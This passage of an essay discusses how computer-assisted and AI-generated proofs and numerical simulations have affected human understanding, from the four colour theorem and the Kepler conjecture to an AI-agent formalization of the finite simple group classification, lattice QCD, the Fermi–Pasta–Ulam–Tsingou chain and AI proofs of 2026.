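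Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced their proof of the four color theorem in 1976, after about 1,200 hours of computing. A 1989 version lists 1,482 arrangements of points. They found their list by discharging, a method of Heinrich Heesch's. Each point with d neighbors gets a charge of 6 − d, so that the total is 12. Moving charge between nearby points by fixed rules doesn't change the total, so some point must end up with a positive charge. The surroundings in which that can happen form an unavoidable set, meaning that at least one of them must appear.

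So people had worked out the strategy before the computer did the checking. The computer scientist Richard Lipton, who argued with two co-authors in 1979 that theorems become reliable through a social process, heard Haken speak about the proof at Yale. Lipton (2009) writes in *The Four Color Theorem* that Haken said he and Appel had done only the last 20 percent. Haken had also learned something from the project that a printout of checked cases doesn't contain. He could look at a small arrangement and almost always see at once whether it was reducible, although the computer took a long time to decide.

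### What graph theorists learned after 1976

Many mathematicians disliked the result. *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time* (Calude, 2001) quotes Paul Halmos's complaint that "We don't learn anything from the proof". Another critic predicted that "no first-rate mathematician would now work any more on it", because nobody could be the first to prove it. A decent proof, he feared, might therefore come much later or never. Dan Archdeacon replied that ugly paintings of gardens hadn't stopped Van Gogh from painting sunflowers. Thurston took the controversy as a sign that mathematicians want understanding as well as certainty.

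Graph theorists kept working on the four-color theorem. In 1997, Robertson, Sanders and colleagues published a simpler proof that still used a computer but needed only 633 arrangements. In 2005, Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner completed a formal proof in the proof assistant Coq, covering both the argument and the computation. This addressed Pierre Deligne's fear that a computer's mistakes would be hard to find. Gonthier later wrote that formalizing a proof forces people to understand why it works.

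Further proofs have used longer lists to get stronger results. *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (Steinberger, 2009) needed 2,822 arrangements because it allowed only the simplest kind of reducibility, and so confirmed a conjecture of several earlier researchers. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 8,200. It guarantees a number of reducible arrangements proportional to the size of the network, whereas earlier proofs guarantee only one (or a short cycle that serves the same purpose). These include arrangements in "flat" parts of the network, where the charge is zero after discharging.

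This also makes colouring faster. A program based on the 1997 proof removes a fixed number of points at a time, and each removal takes time proportional to the number of points, n, so the total time grows like n². With many reducible arrangements available at once, the program can shrink the network by a fixed fraction each time, and the total time grows like n log n. For a million points, n² is a trillion, while n log n is about 20 million.

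Inoue and colleagues intend people to read and understand their whole argument except the running of the programs, which handle more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods by grouping them. They used a computer wherever the code was easier to understand than a case analysis by hand. So the amounts of computation and insight have both grown since 1976.

Discharging has also spread well beyond map colouring. *An Introduction to the Discharging Method via Graph Coloring* (Cranston and West, 2013) teaches it with an example that needs no computer. If the points of a network have fewer than three neighbours on average, then some point has at most one neighbour, or some point has exactly two neighbours, at least one of which has at most five neighbours.

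To prove this, assume that the network contains neither, and give each point a charge equal to its number of neighbours. Let every point with two neighbours take ½ from each neighbour, which raises its charge to 3. Points with three, four or five neighbours lose nothing. A point with d neighbours, where d is at least 6, gives away at most d/2 and so keeps at least 3. Every point now has a charge of at least 3 and the total charge hasn't changed, so the average number of neighbours can't be below 3.

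Cranston and West mention other uses in geometry, in breaking networks into parts and in studying how infections spread. The survey *Total Colourings* (2018) says that Appel and Haken's proof brought the method to prominence, so an unreadable proof seems to have drawn attention to a method that people can read. But the method is older than its name, and people might have adopted it widely without their proof.

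The computer proof of the four-colour theorem has not led to a proof that a person can check unaided. Every correct proof still uses a computer, as Inoue and colleagues note. Robin Thomas, who co-wrote the 1997 proof, called the theorem "not yet fully understood" in *An update on the Four-Color Theorem*, and the website Theorem of the Day describes graph colouring in general in similar terms. We can't tell whether using a computer delayed a better proof, because there may be no short one to find.

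### The Kepler conjecture

Thomas Hales announced in 1998 that he had proved the Kepler conjecture, which says that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The conjecture is hard to prove because a denser arrangement is possible around a single sphere. A sphere that fits exactly inside a regular dodecahedron fills about 75.5% of it, whereas the grocer's packing fills about 74% of space. Dodecahedra don't fit together without gaps, so the proof has to show that any extra density around one sphere is offset by lower density around its neighbours. Hales did this by moving volume between neighbouring cells, much as discharging moves charge.

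László Fejes Tóth suggested in the 1950s that proving the Kepler conjecture could be reduced to a finite calculation, so people understood the general plan decades before anyone could carry it out. Hales used computers to examine about 5,000 arrangements of spheres and solve about 100,000 optimization problems. Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on the proof for years and reported in 2003 that they were 99 percent certain it was correct. Lipton recalls that Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, said at a Royal Society meeting in 2004 that the computer parts "have resisted all efforts at checking by humans".

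Hales then started a project to produce a formal proof, which he and his collaborators finished in 2014. It supplied the missing 1 percent of certainty. To make the proof easier to formalize, Hales also reorganized it around a simpler way of dividing up space, based on an idea of Christian Marchal's, and wrote a book presenting the new version for human readers. He used the same methods to settle another conjecture of Fejes Tóth's, about packings in which every sphere touches twelve others.

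Mathematicians outside the project also kept working on sphere packing. Viazovska's proof in eight dimensions, which came 18 years after Hales's announcement, uses a single well-chosen function and is short enough for an expert to read. It shows that the unwieldy proof in three dimensions hadn't discouraged mathematicians from looking for an elegant one in eight. Her method doesn't give the exact answer in three dimensions, though, so it doesn't explain the Kepler conjecture.

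### Short machine proofs in algebra

People planned the proofs of the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture, and computers worked through the cases. In 1996, William McCune's program EQP found the central argument itself for a problem that Herbert Robbins had posed in the 1930s.

The problem concerns Boolean algebra, the algebra of "or" and "not". One of its laws is

not( not(x or y) or not(x or not y) ) = x

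If x is true, both inner "or" statements are true, so the outer bracket is false and its negation is true. If x is false, the outer bracket becomes "not y or y", which is always true, so its negation is false. The law therefore holds in ordinary logic. Robbins asked whether, conversely, an operation and a kind of negation that obey this law must obey all the laws of Boolean algebra, if the order and grouping of terms don't matter. Alfred Tarski and his students worked on the question but didn't solve it.

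Steve Winker had shown that it was enough to find elements with one of a few simple properties, such as c and d with c + d = c, where + corresponds to "or". EQP took about eight days to prove that such elements exist. The proof fits on a page, but its intermediate expressions are long, with many nested negations, and McCune gave readers no hint of why they were the right ones to consider.

The proof was short enough for people to rework. Bernd Dahn published a simplified version in 1998, and Louis Kauffman rewrote it in a graphical notation that lets a person follow the steps. Both digested a machine's argument in the sense that Tao recommends. It is less clear how much they learned that applies elsewhere, since the new versions made the derivation easier to follow but didn't turn it into a general method.

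Wolfram's single axiom for Boolean algebra has resisted similar treatment. Write a · b for "not both a and b". In 2000 Wolfram found with the help of an automated prover that one equation generates the whole subject:

((a · b) · c) · (a · ((a · c) · a)) = c

Checking that ordinary logic satisfies the equation is again easy. If a is false, a combined with anything is true, and the left side becomes "not not c", which is c. If a is true, the left side also reduces to c in a few lines. Deriving every other law from this equation is hard, and the machine's derivation is a long chain of lemmas, most of which resemble nothing in a textbook.

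In a 2025 essay, *Who Can Understand the Proof?*, Wolfram reported that nobody, himself included, had made much progress in understanding the proof in a quarter of a century. But few other people had a reason to try, because logicians already understood Boolean algebra through better axioms and no important theorem depends on this axiom. The case shows that a machine proof can stay unexplained for 25 years, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen to a result that many mathematicians needed.

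### A proof of 200 terabytes

The 200-terabyte proof that Paulson defends is about Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. In the 1980s Ronald Graham asked whether one could colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no triple has only one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825.

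A smaller problem of the same kind has a proof that is easy to follow. If each number from 1 to 5 is coloured red or blue, then a + b = c must occur in one colour, where a and b may be equal. Let 1 be red. Then 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2, and 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4. This makes 3 blue, because 1 + 3 = 4. Now 5 can't be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, and it can't be blue, because 2 + 3 = 5.

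The Pythagorean problem ends the same way. For example, 7,825 forms a triple with 625 and 7,800, and another with 5,180 and 5,865. If the first pair is red and the second pair blue, no colour remains for 7,825. Nobody can explain why every successful colouring up to 7,824 leads to a conflict like this. The computer proved that they all do by splitting the problem into about a million parts and refuting each one.

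There was no earlier understanding of the number 7,825 to lose. Researchers learned how to split such problems well, and Heule and others have since used the approach on several more. Interest in the mathematics also continued. In 2023 Nikos Frantzikinakis, Oleksiy Klurman and Joel Moreira used methods from number theory to prove that, with any finite number of colours, two members of some Pythagorean triple have the same colour. Whether all three must match is still a natural question for more than two colours, and the 200-terabyte proof gives little help with it.

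### A human proof that few people can follow

The classification of finite simple groups shows how much understanding can weaken even without computers. A group describes the symmetries of something, and simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, roughly as primes are of whole numbers. The theorem is that every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) reports that the original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

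Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups was complete. One large case was still open, and Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it only in 2004, with another 1,221 pages, according to the Chinese technology report *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (机器之心, 2026). For two decades, other mathematicians had relied on the theorem while its proof was incomplete. Historians now study the episode partly for the role of trust and consensus in it, a theme of Remmert and Waldecker's *Big mathematics*.

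Most of the proof's authors worked on it between the 1950s and the 1980s. Someone who joined at 25 in 1980 turned 60 in 2015. By then a few of them were trying to pass on what they knew. Aschbacher, Smith, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon had written a 350-page overview, which Scientific American described as the short version. *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015) covers a complete rewriting of the proof, which Solomon and others were partway through. In the *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), a record of Lean users' discussions, one contributor thought it hopeless to get people to formalize such a long proof and suggested it as a challenge for AI.

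The company Axiom Math took on that challenge in October 2026. Over 24 days its staff directed dozens of AI agents that wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean, or about 2,900 lines for each page of the original. The formalization followed the first-generation proof, not the rewriting (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*). The work exposed many small errors in the published papers, and the formalization departed from them more notably in 34 places. For example, a lemma in Aschbacher and Smith's volume states that two quantities are equal. The agents found a group for which one of them is 1 where the equation requires 2, and the team had to rework the later steps that used the lemma.

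The most serious problem concerned the unbalanced group theorem. In *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, Cook (2026) writes O(G) for the largest normal subgroup of G that has an odd number of elements, where G is a group. Normal subgroups are the ones by which mathematicians can divide a group. Let t be an element of G that is its own inverse, and let C(t) be the set of elements of G that commute with t. The group is unbalanced if, for some such t, O(C(t)) doesn't lie inside O(G).

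The rearrangements of seven cards that use an even number of swaps form an unbalanced group. This group is simple, so O(G) contains only the rearrangement that moves nothing. Let t swap card 1 with card 2 and card 3 with card 4. Rotating cards 5, 6 and 7 commutes with t, and the three rotations, including the one that moves nothing, form O(C(t)). Two of them are not in O(G), so the group is unbalanced. The theorem classifies all unbalanced groups.

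John Walter's 1986 proof doesn't work, although the theorem is true. The proof assumes that a certain operation on one family of groups always leads back to the same family, but the agents found an exception, PSL₂(49). This is a group of 2 × 2 matrices whose entries come from a number system with 49 elements. That system has a symmetry that fixes only seven elements, and the matrices it fixes lead to PSL₂(7), which is outside Walter's family.

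Axiom's team asked Lyons and Solomon for advice. A theory Solomon developed in 1976 gave them the main idea for a new route, and the agents proved a new result in group theory to complete it. Afterwards, according to 机器之心, Axiom's mathematicians noticed that the first-generation methods contained a shorter route that didn't need the new result.

A false step in a proof written entirely by people went unnoticed for forty years, although mathematicians cited the theorem constantly. The machine check found it, but two people who had helped build the classification knew where to look for a repair. If the gap had been found thirty years later, there might have been nobody left with their experience to ask. An AI system might have found a way around the gap without them, but then the field would have had a complete formal proof and nobody who knew why the old argument had failed.

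### Whether people stopped looking

An unexplained proof can reduce understanding only indirectly, by stopping people from looking for a better proof or from learning the subject, because it takes away nothing they already know. The prediction that Calude quotes is of such an indirect effect, and it is reasonable given how much credit mathematicians give for being first.

A fall in the number of people working on map colouring after 1976 would be the clearest evidence for it. Calude reports no such fall, but neither she nor the critics she quotes count papers or researchers. Later proofs show that some people continued, as does Lipton's account. He describes considerable interest in a proof without a computer search, and he tried to find one with three graduate students. They showed that colouring the lines of certain networks with three colours and relatively few errors would be enough,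 but they hadn't found a way to do it.

These examples can't rule out a decline, since we hear about the people who carried on and not about those who chose another problem. A better test would measure how the yearly share of graph theory papers on colouring flat maps changed after 1976, and compare that with the change for a famous problem that stayed open. This test could still miss a decline. If 50 papers a year sought a proof before 1976, and 50 a year applied discharging to other problems afterwards, the total would stay the same even though the search for an explanation had stopped.

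People learned more about colouring and packing after the machine proofs, partly by reworking them. This evidence suggests that computer-assisted proofs did not destroy insight. They may still have delayed or prevented some explanations of the four colour theorem and Wolfram's axiom.

### The objection that understanding is always being lost

Heidari and Mohseni consider an objection to their own argument: even if the weaker claim is true, it is no cause for concern, because science has always lost some understanding and coped. They agree that no community understands everything, but ask whether a practice moves a community towards or away from understanding. They reply that past losses were mostly transfers of understanding to specialists whom others could still question.

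The classification of finite simple groups supports the objection more than they allow. The specialists who were supposed to hold the understanding for everyone else were few and aging, and they had missed a false step in the proof. Other mathematicians went on using the theorem with no visible harm. But two of those specialists made the repair, as the reply would lead us to expect. Passing understanding on to a small group can be fragile and still be much better than not passing it on.

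Heidari and Mohseni also explain why mathematicians came to accept the four colour proof. Its plan was a human one, and mathematicians could follow the plan as well as the code that worked through the cases. The same was true of Hales's proof and, in large part, of the 200-terabyte proof. Since 1976, then, machines have mostly carried out human plans. EQP's solution of the Robbins problem and the proof of Wolfram's axiom are closer to what an AI prover does when it finds its own approach. Of these two, people have managed to understand only EQP's proof, which fits on a page.

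## What reliance on computation did to understanding in physics and chemistry

Physicists and chemists began to rely on computed answers in the early 1950s, more than twenty years before mathematicians used a computer to prove the four colour theorem. A computed energy can be correct even if nobody can say why it has that value, much like a theorem whose proof nobody has read. Physicists and chemists have no proof-checking kernel to verify their approximations, but they can compare the result with an experiment.

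### Why hydrogen atoms pair up

In 1976 the chemist E. Bright Wilson compared measured and calculated values for the energy needed to split a hydrogen molecule into two atoms. The values are in cm⁻¹, an energy unit spectroscopists use, and D stands for deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen.

| Molecule | Measured | Calculated |
|---|---|---|
| H₂ | 36,117.3 | 36,117.9 |
| HD | 36,406.2 | 36,405.5 |
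| D₂ | 36,748.9 | 36,748.2 |

The calculated and measured bond energies of the hydrogen molecule agree to better than 1 part in 50,000. To calculate the bond energy, theorists write a long formula for how the two electrons are distributed and adjust its constants until the molecule's energy is as low as possible. A reader learns from the result how strong the bond is, but not why hydrogen atoms form pairs and helium atoms don't.

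A much simpler model explains that. An electron on a lone atom has energy E. When two identical atoms come close, an electron can occupy either of two states that extend over both atoms. An electron in the lower state, with energy E − b, is often between the nuclei, while one in the higher state, with energy E + b, seldom is. Each state holds at most two electrons, and electrons fill the lower state first.

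| Molecule | Electrons | Total energy | Energy saved by bonding |
|---|---|---|---|
| H₂⁺ | 1 | E − b | b |
| H₂ | 2 | 2E − 2b | 2b |
| He₂⁺ | 3 | 3E − b | b |
| He₂ | 4 | 4E | 0 |

E and b have different values for hydrogen and helium, but the pattern is the same. Experiments confirm that the first three molecules hold together, while two neutral helium atoms attract each other so weakly that chemists don't count the attraction as a bond.

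The model is crude, implying that H₂⁺ is half as strongly bound as H₂, whereas the measured figure is about 59%. But a chemist who knows the model can predict, without calculating anything, that removing an electron weakens a hydrogen molecule and creates a bond between two helium atoms. The precise calculation has to start again for each molecule. A reader might spot the pattern in four computed energies, but would still have to think of the shared states to explain it.

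### Insight or numbers

Paul Dirac wrote in 1929 that physicists already knew the laws behind all of chemistry, but that the equations were too hard to solve. *The Physicists, the Chemists and the Pragmatics of Explanation* quotes his call for approximate methods to explain complex systems "without too much computation". Theorists could respond by looking for structure in the exact equations or by inventing simpler models, such as the model with two shared states.

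Computers could give chemists answers without insight. The British theoretical chemist Charles Coulson objected to this in 1959, and Thiel's 2011 editorial *Theoretical Chemistry* opens with Coulson's plea: "Give us insight, not numbers." Thiel holds that the discipline's main task has always been to supply the concepts and terms that chemists need to understand their subject.

Robert Mulliken, who helped to develop the theory of shared electron states, remarked in 1965 that as calculations become more accurate, "the concepts tend to vanish into thin air". Jensen (1991), in *Concepts vs. Accuracy??*, quotes a textbook that illustrates this with the helium atom. The simple model treats each electron as if it were alone with a nucleus of charge Z. The true charge is 2, but the other electron screens part of it. In units of 27.2 electronvolts, the energy is

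Z² − 27Z/8

The energy is lowest at Z = 27/16, or about 1.69, so each electron screens the other from about a third of a unit of charge. The resulting energy is −77.5 electronvolts, and the true value is −79.0. The error is only 2%, but that is 1.5 electronvolts, a third of the energy of the bond in H₂, so chemists often need a more accurate value. A formula with about a hundred terms is extremely accurate, but none of its constants has a simple meaning like "the charge that an electron feels".

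Roald Hoffmann, who shared the 1981 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, has defended Coulson's side for decades. In his best-known work, he and Robert Woodward used the symmetry of electron states to explain how certain carbon chains close into a ring on heating. The two ends of a four-carbon chain turn in the same direction, while those of a similar six-carbon chain turn in opposite directions. In general, the ends turn the same way when 4, 8 or 12 electrons take part and opposite ways when 6, 10 or 14 do, so a chemist can predict the product by counting electrons. In *Qualitative thinking in the age of modern computational chemistry* (1998), Hoffmann argued that chemists still needed this kind of qualitative thinking when they could calculate very accurately, because predicting differs from understanding. He also suspected that working through a computer can get in the way of understanding.

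Hoffmann and Malrieu made the case at length in *Simulation vs. Understanding* (2020). They link explanation closely to teaching and borrow the mathematician René Thom's phrase "To predict is not to explain". In the second of the essay's three parts, they describe how simulation got the better of Hoffmann himself. They go on to discuss machine learning, and argue that a proposed cause, even a provisional one, gives deeper understanding than a correlation. Their evidence is mostly personal experience, case studies and philosophy. In *The Best Numbers Are in Sight. But Understanding?*, a 2023 chapter that responds to AI, they acknowledge that readers may put their scepticism down to age, since both are in their eighties.

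A year before the essay, Neese, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) took the opposing view in *Chemistry and Quantum Mechanics in 2019*, proposing to change Coulson's slogan to "give us insight and numbers". They argued that chemists can now do accurate calculations on large molecules and then use other tools to interpret the results in chemical language. They supported this with examples from organic and inorganic chemistry, surfaces and magnetic molecules.

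One such tool is energy decomposition, which splits a computed energy into parts with familiar names. Suppose two molecules attract each other with 6 units of energy. A decomposition might attribute 9 units of attraction to electric charges and 5 to fluctuations in the electron clouds, then subtract 8 for repulsion between electrons. A chemist could then guess that removing a charged group would weaken the attraction. But another method might divide the same 6 units as 7 plus 6 minus 7. Quantum mechanics fixes the total, but the parts depend partly on the definitions chemists choose, so chemists still have to judge the explanation.

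Neese also recalls in the Max-Planck-Institut für Kohlenforschung's *100 years of quantum chemistry* (2025) that chemists became able to calculate an entire protein by quantum mechanics in 2013, but that "it did not teach us anything new about the protein itself". The calculation didn't capture the surrounding liquid or the protein's constantly changing shape, which also affect its behaviour.

Hoffmann and Malrieu don't reject computation either. In the last part of their essay, they see a role for both people who seek facts and people who seek understanding, and they describe in detail two cases where calculation and theory were closely intertwined. Both sides therefore agree that chemists can get insight from accurate calculations if they do some further work, but they differ over how likely chemists are to do that work. Both sides choose good examples, which show that chemists can gain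 insight this way but not how often they do.

### Simulations that gave the expected answer

The physicist Kadanoff, who ran simulations himself, criticized how they were often used in physics. In *Excellence in Computer Simulation* (2003), he said that a simulation should explore new territory, answer a well-posed question or help somebody choose a design. He complained that simulations too often "only yield what was desired from the beginning".

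One of Kadanoff's examples was a 2002 paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory that reported signs of nuclear fusion in collapsing bubbles, along with a simulation that supported the finding. The researchers had set the pressure in the simulation to about ten times what the apparatus directly produced, to allow for effects inside clusters of bubbles. Later work seemed to disprove the finding. Kadanoff objected that with such an uncontrolled adjustment, the simulation could neither support nor refute it.

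Something similar had happened with bubbles that emit light when sound waves squeeze them. Early experimenters reported that the flashes were far shorter than they are, and theorists proposed exotic mechanisms to explain them. Most simulations did nothing to rule out these mechanisms. One simulation got the physics essentially right, but opinion changed only when an experiment in 1997 measured longer flashes.

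Kadanoff's third case concerns a heavy fluid lying on a lighter one. The two mix in fingers and plumes, and after time t the mixed layer has a depth of roughly

α · A · g · t²

where g is the strength of gravity and A depends on the two densities. An experiment, a theory and one simulation gave α as about 0.06. The other simulations, from several groups, gave 0.03 or less, so their mixed layers were at most half as deep. To save computing time, simulators usually left out viscosity and surface tension. Without them nobody can prove that the problem has a definite answer, or that finer calculations will approach one. In a related simulation of breaking waves, four runs that differed only in resolution produced different amounts of spray, and the amount didn't change steadily as the resolution improved.

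These are mainly failures of correctness, so they are weaker evidence about the danger of correct results that nobody understands. But Kadanoff's diagnosis applies to correct results too. He thought that researchers had used simulations to illustrate what they already believed, when they should have used them to eliminate wrong ideas. When a simulation produced the number they expected, they had no reason to think further.

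His counterexample comes from models of the Sun, which predicted far more of the particles called neutrinos than detectors caught. Because the same models correctly predicted the Sun's vibrations, physicists trusted them and looked for the error elsewhere, eventually giving up the assumption that neutrinos have no mass. American Scientist's *The Truth about Models* adds that a huge simulation with many adjustable parameters can make a problem look solved when it isn't. Weather models also have adjustable parameters, but forecasters test them every day.

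### Particle masses without a proof of confinement

Protons and neutrons consist of quarks, which exchange particles called gluons. Antipov (2026) explains in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами* that the quarks' own masses account for only a small part of a proton's mass, and the rest comes from motion and interaction. Light rays pass through each other almost undisturbed, but gluons act on one another because they carry the kind of charge they respond to. This makes the equations too hard to solve by hand at the scale of a proton.

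Physicists solve them numerically by replacing space and time with a grid, or lattice. A computer generates many random arrangements of the gluon field, with probabilities set by the theory. The physicists then calculate an average, C(t), that links the creation of a proton at one moment with its detection t steps later. After the first few steps, C shrinks by nearly the same factor each time, and that factor gives the mass:

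m = ln( C(t) / C(t + 1) )

Suppose C falls from 0.050 to 0.031 in one step. Then m is 0.478 in grid units. If the grid spacing is 10⁻¹⁶ metres, that corresponds to about 943 MeV, the unit particle physicists usually use for mass. In 2008 a collaboration from Budapest, Marseille and Wuppertal calculated the average mass of the proton and neutron as 936 MeV, with an uncertainty of about 4%. The measured value is 939 MeV.

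Nobody has ever seen a quark on its own, a fact that physicists call confinement. In the usual picture, as Antipov describes it, if something pulls a quark and an antiquark apart, the gluon field between them forms a narrow tube, like a stretched string, whose energy grows with its length. Eventually there is enough energy to create a new quark and antiquark, leaving two pairs instead of two free particles. Lattice calculations support this picture, but physicists would also like to derive it from the theory. Kenneth Wilson introduced the lattice method in 1974 and derived confinement by hand for a coarse grid, but there is no accepted derivation for the ever finer grids that approach real space.

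The theory's foundations did change in 2026. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its models had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes gluons without quarks. A committee of physicists led by the Nobel laureate David Gross reviewed the proof and reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, which the construction passed.

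That proof does not establish the mass gap, the claim that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. Lattice calculations put this mass at a little under twice the proton's, so physicists have a fair estimate of a number they can't yet prove is positive. Even a proof might leave them without an explanation if it were too hard to read.

*Yang-Mills Exists*, a post on the physics blog 4gravitons (2026), gives some support to the suspicion that good numerical results discouraged people from looking for the reasons behind them. Few people worked on the Yang-Mills existence problem, because they thought it too difficult and not very urgent, and physicists who wanted to describe the real world already had well-tested approximations and simulations. But the difficulty alone might have kept people away.

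Physicists have also learned things from lattice calculations that they can't learn from experiments. In a simulation, they can make the quarks heavier or remove them altogether, and see how the proton's mass or the force between quarks changes. This shows them what a result depends on, which is part of explaining it.

### A vibrating chain that returned to its start

The best evidence that computation can create understanding comes from one of the first computer experiments. In the early 1950s Enrico Fermi, John Pasta and Stanislaw Ulam wanted to see how a vibrating crystal settles into thermal equilibrium. They modelled it as a chain of up to 64 masses joined by springs, and Mary Tsingou programmed the MANIAC computer at Los Alamos to follow the motion. If xᵢ is how far mass i has moved from its resting place, then in suitable units its acceleration is

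(xᵢ₊₁ − 2xᵢ + xᵢ₋₁) + α[(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)² − (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁)²]

The first part describes ideal springs, which alone would make the chain vibrate in separate patterns called modes, like the fundamental and overtones of a guitar string, with each mode keeping its energy. The part with α makes the springs slightly imperfect, which lets the modes exchange energy. The researchers put all the energy into the slowest mode and expected it to spread evenly over the rest.

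At first the energy did spread to other modes. But as Kadanoff tells it, they kept the computer running, and at one "magic moment" nearly all the energy was back in the mode where it had started. According to *Readers elaborate on fashion and truth, fact and theory* in Physics Today, Fermi affectionately called this a "little discovery". Their 1955 report credits Tsingou with a share of the work but doesn't list her as an author. In *Fermi, Pasta, Ulam and a mysterious lady*, Dauxois (2008) asked physicists to add her name to the problem, and many now do.

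The computer's answer was correct, but it took ten years to explain. *The Fermi-Pasta-Ulam "numerical experiment"* describes two approaches. In one, researchers studied how the modes exchange energy. They eventually got help from a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov announced and that Jürgen Moser and Vladimir Arnold proved. It states that a small disturbance to a solvable system leaves most of its motions nearly periodic. The theorem made the energy's return less mysterious but didn't predict when it would happen. With a strong enough disturbance, the energy does spread quickly.

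Norman Zabusky and Martin Kruskal looked instead at the shape of the chain. They found that long, smooth waves on it approximately obey the equation

∂u/∂t + u · ∂u/∂x + δ² · ∂³u/∂x³ = 0

where u is the height of the wave at position x and time t, and δ is a small constant. Diederik Korteweg and Gustav de Vries had published this equation in 1895 to explain a solitary wave that John Scott Russell had seen travelling along a canal. As *Computer experiments and visualization in mathematics and physics* (2022) recounts, it had then lain dormant for nearly seventy years.

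The second term makes the higher parts of a wave travel faster, so its front steepens. The third term spreads out sharp features. In a hump of the right shape, the two effects balance exactly, so the hump travels without changing. A hump twice as high moves twice as fast and is narrower by a factor of √2.

In 1965, Zabusky and Kruskal reported a computer simulation that started with a smooth wave on a closed loop. The wave broke up into a row of humps of different heights. Taller humps caught up with shorter ones, and both emerged from the collision with their old shape and speed, only slightly displaced. Zabusky and Kruskal named the humps solitons because they behaved so much like particles. *Martin David Kruskal* (2017) traces the word to Russell's "solitary wave".

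Solitons explain why the energy comes back. Three runners who start together on a circular track and run one, two and three laps an hour soon spread out, but after an hour all three are back at the start. Solitons also travel at different speeds, so they separate and later come close to their original arrangement, which rebuilds the smooth wave. The period that Zabusky and Kruskal calculated closely matches the one in the original experiment, according to *Nonlinear Physics*.

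Two years later Kruskal and three colleagues found a way to solve the equation exactly. *Dispersive Fractalization in Linear and Nonlinear Fermi-Pasta-Ulam-Tsingou Lattices* (2020) credits the discovery of the soliton with creating "an entirely new branch of mathematics", the study of nonlinear wave equations that can be solved this way.

*The Fermi-Pasta-Ulam "numerical experiment"* suggests that the ten-year delay in solving the puzzle would probably have been shorter if someone had looked carefully at the chain's shape. The original researchers tracked the energy of each mode, which showed that something strange was happening but hid the moving humps.

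### When a surprise led to a theory

Kadanoff describes several other discoveries that began in the same way. Berni Alder and Tom Wainwright simulated hard spheres that only bounce off one another, and to everyone's surprise the spheres froze into a solid. Edward Lorenz restarted a calculation from rounded numbers and got a very different result, which led him to discover chaos.

Mitchell Feigenbaum used a desk calculator to study formulas such as x → r · x · (1 − x), in which each result becomes the next input. When r is a little below 3, the numbers settle on one value. At r = 3 they begin to alternate between two values, and they begin to cycle among four at about r = 3.449, eight at 3.544 and sixteen at 3.564. The gaps between these values of r are 0.449, 0.095 and 0.020, each nearly five times smaller than the one before. The ratio between successive gaps approaches 4.669, and Feigenbaum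 found the same number for quite different formulas. He then developed a theory to explain why.

In all these cases the researchers used a model simple enough to rerun and vary, and had a definite expectation that turned out to be wrong. The protein calculation that Neese describes had neither advantage, since it involved hundreds or thousands of atoms and he mentions no prediction about the protein that it could have overturned. American Scientist's *Approximating Reality* criticizes the belief that simulating a complex system with enough computing power will produce insight, even if researchers have no scientific question in mind. It cites the billion-euro Human Brain Project, whose simulations failed to replace laboratory experiments.

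A simple model and a surprising result don't produce understanding unless someone investigates further. Zabusky and Kruskal spent years on a puzzle that others had left unsolved, and they had to plot the results in a new way to solve it. In the simulations that Kadanoff criticized, researchers had often stopped once the output matched their expectations.

The evidence for what people came to understand through computation is mostly the recollections and chosen examples of eminent scientists. Physicists and chemists have, however, measured how well calculations agree with experiments, as with the energy of H₂ and the mass of the proton. The examples also favour success, because a calculation that founds a new branch of mathematics becomes famous, while thousands of calculations that taught nobody anything remain obscure. They show that unexplained results can lead to great insight, but we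 can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

Surprise also matters for machine proofs. Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so learning that it is true gives them no new puzzle like the one Fermi's chain presented. An AI system's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is closer to Fermi's chain, since it gave mathematicians a small, explicit object that they could examine and vary.

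## What people have understood of the AI proofs of 2026

Mathematicians explained some of the AI results of 2026 on the day they appeared. Other results have a complete formal proof that nobody can yet explain from beginning to end. Comparing the two groups gives some idea of how quickly people come to understand AI proofs and what slows them down. However, the comparison overstates the speed, because experts mostly chose to work on famous problems.

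### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives almost 2n pairs, and a finer grid can give more. Because 65 is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4², most points in a large grid with spacing 1/√65 have 16 others at distance one, such as the point 8 steps across and 1 up, or the point 7 across and 4 up. Each pair involves two points, so this gives about 8n pairs. Numbers that are the sum of two squares in more ways give more pairs, but the gain grows very slowly. Mathematicians expected that no arrangement could do essentially better, so that for any fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the number of pairs would stay below n^1.01 once n was large enough.

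On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found arrangements with more than n^(1+δ) pairs, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n. Kallel and El Louadi recount that five mathematicians, including Gowers and Litt, posted a short, digested version of the argument the same day. They had checked the argument themselves, and they traced its crucial ideas to earlier work in number theory. One of the five, Will Sawin, later supplied an explicit constant.

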